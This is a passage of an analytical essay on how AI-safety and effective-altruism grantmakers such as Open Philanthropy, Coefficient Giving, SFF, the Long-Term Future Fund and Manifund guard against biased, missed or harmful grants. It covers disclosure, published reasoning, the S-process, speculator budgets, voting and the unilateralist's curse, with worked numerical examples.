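A funder that issues a request for proposals wants to change what people study. If nobody changed their plans in response, the request would only help the funder find people already doing the work. When a call for research on securing AI models leads people to study that topic, there is little reason to object unless the topic was a bad choice or the call drew them away from something better.

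Individual advice can also improve a project. Hazell gives the example of program officer Jake Mendel, who encouraged the founders of Theorem, a code-verification company, to be even more ambitious. The researcher in the model may be wrong about the value of her idea. If another team has privately tried it and failed, the project she values at 10 may be worth 1, and she should want a grantmaker who knows this to tell her.

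If a grantmaker tells a researcher that another team has already tried her experiment and failed, she can ask how theirs worked and perhaps explain why hers is different. She has no stated reason to check when she guesses at a grantmaker's taste and changes her proposal because the program officer used to work on interpretability, or because two friends got grants for building evaluations. A good test is whether she would still make the change if somebody else were paying. She would still avoid an experiment that had already failed, but she would have no reason to add a section on interpretability that she didn't think the project needed.

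Applicants are more likely to guess at what a funder wants when they don't know how it decides. Coefficient Giving published the main criteria for its AI governance call, including a plausible plan for reducing catastrophic risk, a good track record and strategic judgment. It also said that the list was incomplete, that staff would judge applications "holistically", and that most people who sent an initial expression of interest would get no feedback. Applicants who got past both that stage and a fuller proposal could develop their ideas in conversation with the grant investigator, while those rejected at the first stage had the least idea why.

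Researchers could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a rejection. An applicant rejected only because the staff had no time for her proposal may decide that the funder disliked her subject. Suppose a funder has no preference between topics and supports 20% of good proposals on each. If five people submit good proposals on the same topic, there is a 33% chance that the funder rejects all five. If other researchers notice and stop proposing the topic, the field will abandon it even though the funder had nothing against it.

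Publishing exact criteria would reduce this guesswork, but, as Karnofsky warned, applicants can game them. For example, according to the governance call, naming expert advisers could help applicants without a track record, but an applicant can list a famous professor who gives no advice. Still, anyone can game a published rule, whereas a program officer's unwritten preferences are easiest to learn for people who already know her. Criteria about a proposal's quality also mostly encourage people to reword it, while guessing which subjects the officer likes can lead them to change their research question.

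Karnofsky also objects that formal processes make it hard to talk honestly with applicants about their chances. In principle, letting one person decide makes this easier. A program officer who doesn't have to wait for a panel's scores can tell a researcher that she finds the idea unconvincing and why, or that she likes it but has no time to investigate it before the summer. The researcher then knows whether to improve the project, take it to another funder or try again later. But the same shortage of staff that leads to unexplained rejections also makes these conversations less likely.

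## What checks a grantmaker's mistakes?

A program officer who is honest with applicants can still misjudge them. She may favour a friend's project, miss a good one or fund one that does harm, and she may repeat the mistake for years if nobody points it out. Senior staff approve her grants but rely mostly on what she tells them, so a funder needs other ways to catch these errors.

### Friends, housemates and advisers

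In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky argued that Open Philanthropy shouldn't put too much weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual "bubbles", groups whose members reinforce one another's opinions. When a funder sees an issue differently from most of the world, the people it finds most helpful tend to share its view, and some of them will be friends of the staff.

He proposed five precautions:

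- Tell the people making the decision about any relevant connections.
- Look hard for other viewpoints before deciding, including the best counterarguments.
- Have key staff learn the most important issues themselves, where practical, so that they don't depend on friends and advisers.
- Ask how relationships might be distorting the staff's view of a grant.
- Get the opinions of colleagues who have no conflict of interest or social tie.

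Even after all this, Karnofsky expected that many of the staff's friends would strongly support some grants that few other people found interesting. He wanted to be free to make those grants, because refusing a friend's idea might mean missing a hit.

Funders have good reason not to ban ideas from friends, but they can have somebody else judge them. One critic of an Open Philanthropy grant complained that a staff member with a conflict of interest had assessed it when almost any colleague could have done so. Recusal is harder in a team of three, where the applicant's friend may be the only person who understands the research. The friend could still answer colleagues' questions and leave the recommendation to them.

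Disclosure alone doesn't correct a bias. Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI on the page about its $30 million grant, so readers could discount its reasoning, but it had already decided to make the grant.

### From full explanations to database entries

Outsiders can do some of this checking if a funder publishes its reasoning. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. GiveWell needed to show all its reasoning because it existed mainly to make recommendations to the public. Open Philanthropy aimed to give well and share what it learned, and Karnofsky thought it could do that without letting readers check each decision.

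His main reason was the effort that public explanations took. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of his thinking. General readers never saw the full case, so they seldom offered useful criticism, and Open Philanthropy got most of its critical feedback from people who already knew the subject. Having other staff write the explanations also added to the work.

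Publicity could also cause harm. Opponents of a policy campaign could use a write-up to anticipate the grantee's next move. Staff might face harassment. Karnofsky also worried that some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist about AI and others would see it as obsessed with technology.

These are good reasons to keep some details private. The argument that criticism is useless is weaker, because the people who know a field best often want grants in it and so have a reason to be polite. A write-up that only ten people read carefully can still be worth writing if one of them runs another fund and spots a mistake.

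Open Philanthropy continued to publish a short page about most grants. According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted the text, the grant investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. This probably kept the pages accurate, but it also gave the people who liked the grant most a lot of control over how the public saw it.

Coefficient Giving stopped producing these summaries in mid-2025. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each fund's database will include the vast majority of the fund's grants, usually within a few months. The exceptions are grants whose publication might endanger the grantee, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective. Outsiders built the *EA Grants Database*, a website that combines these entries with those of other funders.

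A list of recipients and amounts can reveal possible bias, such as a series of grants to a grantmaker's former colleagues. It helps little in finding errors of reasoning, because readers can't see what the grantmaker expected or which objections she considered. It also omits the applicants she rejected, so readers can't use it to find projects she missed.

Smaller funders have also cut back on explaining their grants. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds used to publish reports outlining their reasons for each grant. The reports took a lot of time, and the funds replaced them with a database. When Oliver Habryka published unusually thorough explanations of grants, one reader predicted that some of the critical comments would make other people less willing to explain their decisions or become grantmakers.

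### What staff can learn from a phone call

Open Philanthropy's regular calls with grantees mainly guard against failing to learn. Under the system Davis described in 2018, staff sort what they hear into updates, lessons and impact. An update is news that makes them expect more or less from the grant. A lesson changes how they think about giving in general, and they expect no lessons from most grants. They count impact only when a major milestone has probably made the world better or worse, so publishing a paper or hiring someone doesn't qualify.

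Open Philanthropy made a grant to Protect the People, a group that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The group aimed to place 150 farmers in 2016 but placed 58. Open Philanthropy learned that American farmers were less interested than it had expected and that getting visas involved more bureaucracy, and it didn't renew the grant, largely for these reasons. Two of the participating farms later secured 59 visas for Haitian workers. The program may therefore have worked better than it seemed, and staff can learn the wrong lesson if they stop following a project when its grant ends.

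When a grant comes up for renewal, the investigator returns to the questions she raised the first time and scores her own predictions. This is a good habit because it stops her from quietly changing what she originally expected. But the same person recommends the grant, interprets the results, and decides whether to ask for more money. A colleague could score the predictions with little extra work.

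### Should grantmakers do other work too?

In 2026 Habryka told Chen that he doesn't believe in grantmaking as a full-time profession, because people who only make grants lose touch with the work they fund. He thought Open Philanthropy had avoided the worst of this while many of its grantmakers, such as Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, were also researchers who published their ideas. He thought Coefficient Giving had completely stopped doing this and very rarely explained its grants in a form that outsiders could check.

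Habryka thinks this matters because wealthy donors find it very hard to tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good. An adviser may recommend respectable grants to keep a donor's trust and gain control of more money. He believes GiveWell overcame this problem by publishing its reasoning, and that this helped persuade Moskovitz to rely on the people who later ran Open Philanthropy.

He is largely right about individual grants, for which the public now gets little more than a database entry. But he goes too far in suggesting that the staff no longer publish ideas. Coefficient Giving publishes an annual letter, detailed calls for proposals and essays on its approach to AI safety, and Muehlhauser has publicly answered critics of his hiring plans. In July 2026 the organisation published a page about increasing that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, and a reader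 of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested that the organisation also support other charity evaluators. Another reader pointed Habryka to a blog called Defenses in Depth, which he hadn't seen before and was pleased to find.

General essays help outsiders judge a funder's strategy, but not whether a particular $5 million grant was sensible. Outsiders know even less about Longview Philanthropy, which doesn't publish its grants. In the comments on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a Longview grantmaker offered to share much more with people who were seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety or advising someone who was. This may satisfy donors, but rejected applicants and independent critics still can't check Longview's decisions.

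The same review suggests that Coefficient Giving list the projects its staff consider good but its donors don't want to fund. This would take little effort, and other funders could then fund projects that would otherwise be missed. Some applicants might not want the publicity, but Coefficient Giving could ask them first.

Habryka's claim that full-time grantmakers lose touch is plausible in a field that changes as quickly as AI, though it is harder to test. But he also thinks that first-time grantmakers are terrible, and that the best grantmakers have spent at least 100 hours on grants while doing other difficult work, ideally founding an organisation. Few people fit that description. One commenter replied that almost all part-time grantmakers are bad at crucial aspects of the job, and neither offered data.

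People who work in the field also have more conflicts of interest. Nate Soares, for example, is president of MIRI and evaluates grants to AI safety groups that may compete with it for money. DARPA instead employs program managers full-time and makes them leave after a few years, to reduce the risk that they lose touch with the field.

Habryka has a financial interest in this argument, because his organisation stands to gain if donors lose confidence in professional grantmakers. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), his announcement of a rival funding platform, sets a 3% fee on the money the platform handles, or about $600,000 on a $20 million round. He is also one of its evaluators, who receive 2% of the grants they recommend. His stake is a stronger reason to doubt his opinion of professional grantmakers than to doubt his complaint about missing explanations, because anyone can check whether Coefficient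 Giving explains its grants.

### Letting the donor decide last

Habryka's platform uses a version of the S-process ("S" stands for "simulation"), which he developed with Andrew Critch and Jaan Tallinn for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Several recommenders each decide how they would spend the money, and the donor chooses how much to trust each of them after seeing the results.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on six recommenders for each round. By 2025 there were twelve, in three separate tracks, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of them. A round works roughly like this:

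1. Recommenders read the applications and disclose any conflicts of interest. Their colleagues vote on whether to exclude them from a decision.
2. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. From these estimates, the software works out how she would spend a budget of any size.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications. The software shows them where they disagree most.
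4. The donor looks at their reasoning, tries out different budgets for them, and sees which grants would result before committing any money.

Suppose Ana and Ben are recommenders and a donor has $1 million. Both want to begin by giving $500,000 to a research lab. After that, Ana would give up to $500,000 to a training course, while Ben would give the same amount to a campaign group. Each thinks the other's second choice is worthless. On Lightcone Commons, recommenders who want to fund the same organisation split the cost in proportion to their budgets, which gives the following results:

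| Ana's budget | Ben's budget | Lab | Training course | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

With the first pair of budgets, Ana pays $300,000 of the lab's grant and Ben pays $200,000. Each then spends the rest of their budget on their own favourites. If both had to approve every grant, only the lab would get one. The donor can read Ben's notes on the campaign group and, if they are unconvincing, move some of Ben's budget to Ana. A donor who prefers a panel can follow a "mean recommender", which averages everybody's values.

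Ana could try to cheat by leaving the lab off her list. If she has $600,000 and Ben has $400,000, Ben would then spend all his money on the lab, and the campaign group would get nothing. The lab would be $100,000 short, but Ana could give her training course $500,000 instead of $300,000. Habryka considers this an important reason for the donor to decide last, because a donor who reads the recommendations closely may notice what Ana is doing.

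The S-process is best at catching missed projects, because an applicant needs to convince only one recommender with a budget. It also deals with bias more firmly than Karnofsky's precautions, since colleagues can exclude someone who doesn't think she is biased. It gives much less protection against harmful grants. If Ben's campaign group is likely to do damage, Ana can argue against it, but only the donor can stop Ben from funding it. Lightcone Commons deliberately doesn't let anyone block another funder's grant.

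All this also takes more time than recommenders have. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that each recommender in SFF's 2026 round had to deal with over 200 applications in an expected 30 hours, which leaves less than nine minutes per application even if they spend the whole time reading. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, has always spent longer than expected, and he thought the process was clearly breaking down under the workload.

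He still views SFF favourably overall. Another recommender from the same round, writing in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but guessed that the grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Both judged a process they had taken part in, long before anyone could know how the grants would turn out.

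Lightcone Commons tries to save time by letting evaluators skip subjects they don't know well. This is sensible, but if only one evaluator understands a subject, applicants in that subject depend on one person again. The 2% fee could also distort evaluators' judgment. Someone who directs $5 million earns $100,000, which gives evaluators a financial incentive to recommend grants that donors will like.

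### Budgets that grow and shrink

SFF gives each speculator a budget, typically $400,000, for quick grants that she can approve on her own. The recommenders in the next main round judge how good each grant was, and SFF raises or lowers her future budget accordingly.

SFF gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The recommenders in the next round judge that the grant was as valuable as spending $33,000 on the best opportunity in the round. In this example, Tallinn has decided to pay speculators back three times the value of their grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If the recommenders had valued the grant at $10,000, she would have received $30,000 and ended up with $180,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the software excludes her own opinion of the grant.

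This helps with failure to learn, because Alice gets feedback within months instead of waiting years to see whether the project succeeds. But the feedback is only other people's opinion, so if she funds a project that everyone else considers absurd, she loses part of her budget even if she is right. SFF still lets her make such grants, though she can't afford many. A second review five years later could return the money to people who turned out to be right, but by then she might have little left to grant.

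### Votes and regrants

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates an application, colleagues can score it from −5 to +5, and the fund generally makes the grant if the average is high enough. If the required average were 2.5, one manager who fears serious harm could stop a project that the others like, since four scores of +3 and one of −5 average 1.4. A manager who is sure she has found something special also couldn't get it funded alone, since one +5 and four scores of +1 average 1.8. The vote is a decent check on bias and harmful grants, but the rule that provides this check also makes the fund miss some unusual projects.

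The FTX Future Fund's regranting program let an applicant try many regranters with different tastes. It began in 2022 and ended when FTX collapsed that November, too soon for anyone to learn much about its long-term results. Regranting adds judges but not donors, so the collapse cut off every regranter's funding at once.

Manifund's regranters are mostly experts who work full-time in AI safety, and Chen wants them to give new projects their first funding. He expects many of those projects to fail. He admits that the regranters have been less active than he would like and have made many of their grants in the last months of the year. An applicant in March may therefore miss out simply because the regranters aren't looking for projects yet.

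The results so far are mostly a matter of opinion. One commenter considered most regranters substantially worse than professional grantmakers and thought Manifund was bad at telling which ones were. Chen linked to a page showing where the regranters had given over the past three years, and after a glance at it the commenter was pleasantly surprised by the 2025 grants. The page couldn't show whether the projects had worked, but it improved an informed critic's opinion. It would be more useful with follow-up reports, such as the one another critic wanted on a regranter's $400,000 grant.

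### Would several large funders make fewer mistakes?

Jack Lewars, the donor adviser, would rather have two organisations of Coefficient Giving's size than one twice as big. If a program officer at one wrongly rejects a project, her counterpart at the other can still fund it. A scandal or a financial collapse at one funder would also do less damage. A single organisation is unlikely to be equally good at judging $100,000 seed grants and $100 million ones, because they require different amounts of investigation and tolerance for risk.

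He accepts that the change would be messy. New funders would probably hire experienced grantmakers away from existing ones and make worse grants at first. Two funders might also pay for the same project without realising it. More seriously, the new organisations might not add many new opinions if they all hired people with similar views. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons, and four of them (Habryka himself, Mowshowitz, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky) were already on SFF's published list of speculators in 2025.

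Having more funders can also make a harmful project more likely to be funded. If five funders consider such a project separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly backing it, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one funds it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if every funder is careful and means well, because the one who acts is usually the one who has overestimated the benefits most.

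Having several funders also helps good projects. If each of the five has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual idea, the chance that at least one will back it is 83%.

| Who decides | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 10% |
| Five independent funders, any of which can act alone | 83% | 41% |
| Five funders that always think alike | 30% | 10% |
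| Five independent funders, with two needed to approve | 47% | 8% |

Adding funders that always think alike doesn't increase the risk of harm, but it doesn't get missed projects funded either. The unilateralist's curse is therefore less of a concern if new funders all hire the same kind of people.

Whether independence is worth the risk depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Going from one funder to five raises the chance that a good project gets funded by 53 percentage points, and the chance that a harmful one does by 31. If good and harmful projects are equally common, five funders acting alone do better than one only when the harm from a typical harmful project is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a typical good one. A failed training course does far less harm than that, but a project that seriously speeds up a dangerous technology may do more.

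Bostrom and his colleagues suggest several remedies, the simplest of which is for funders to share what they know before any of them acts. However, sharing can also spread a false rumour about an applicant to every funder at once. It would help if each funder wrote down its own opinion before hearing the others'.

If the funders can't talk, each should consider what being the only one willing to act would suggest about the project. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful. If a funder with the error rates above likes it, the chance that it is good rises to 75%. If the funder then learns that the other four have independently turned it down, the chance falls to 52%, barely above the original 50%.

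Funders can also agree to follow a group decision, such as a vote. If two of the five funders in the example must approve a project, they fund more good projects and fewer harmful ones than a single funder would. Lewars similarly says that a handful of funders who compare notes are barely unilateralists, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders, few enough to talk to one another.

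A funder that applied these remedies to every grant would have trouble practising hits-based giving, because Karnofsky's ideal grant is one most people doubt. A reasonable compromise is to let any funder act alone when the worst likely result is wasted money, and to ask for a second funder's agreement when a project could do serious and lasting damage. The funders would still have to agree on which projects are that dangerous, and the most enthusiastic funder shouldn't be the one to decide.
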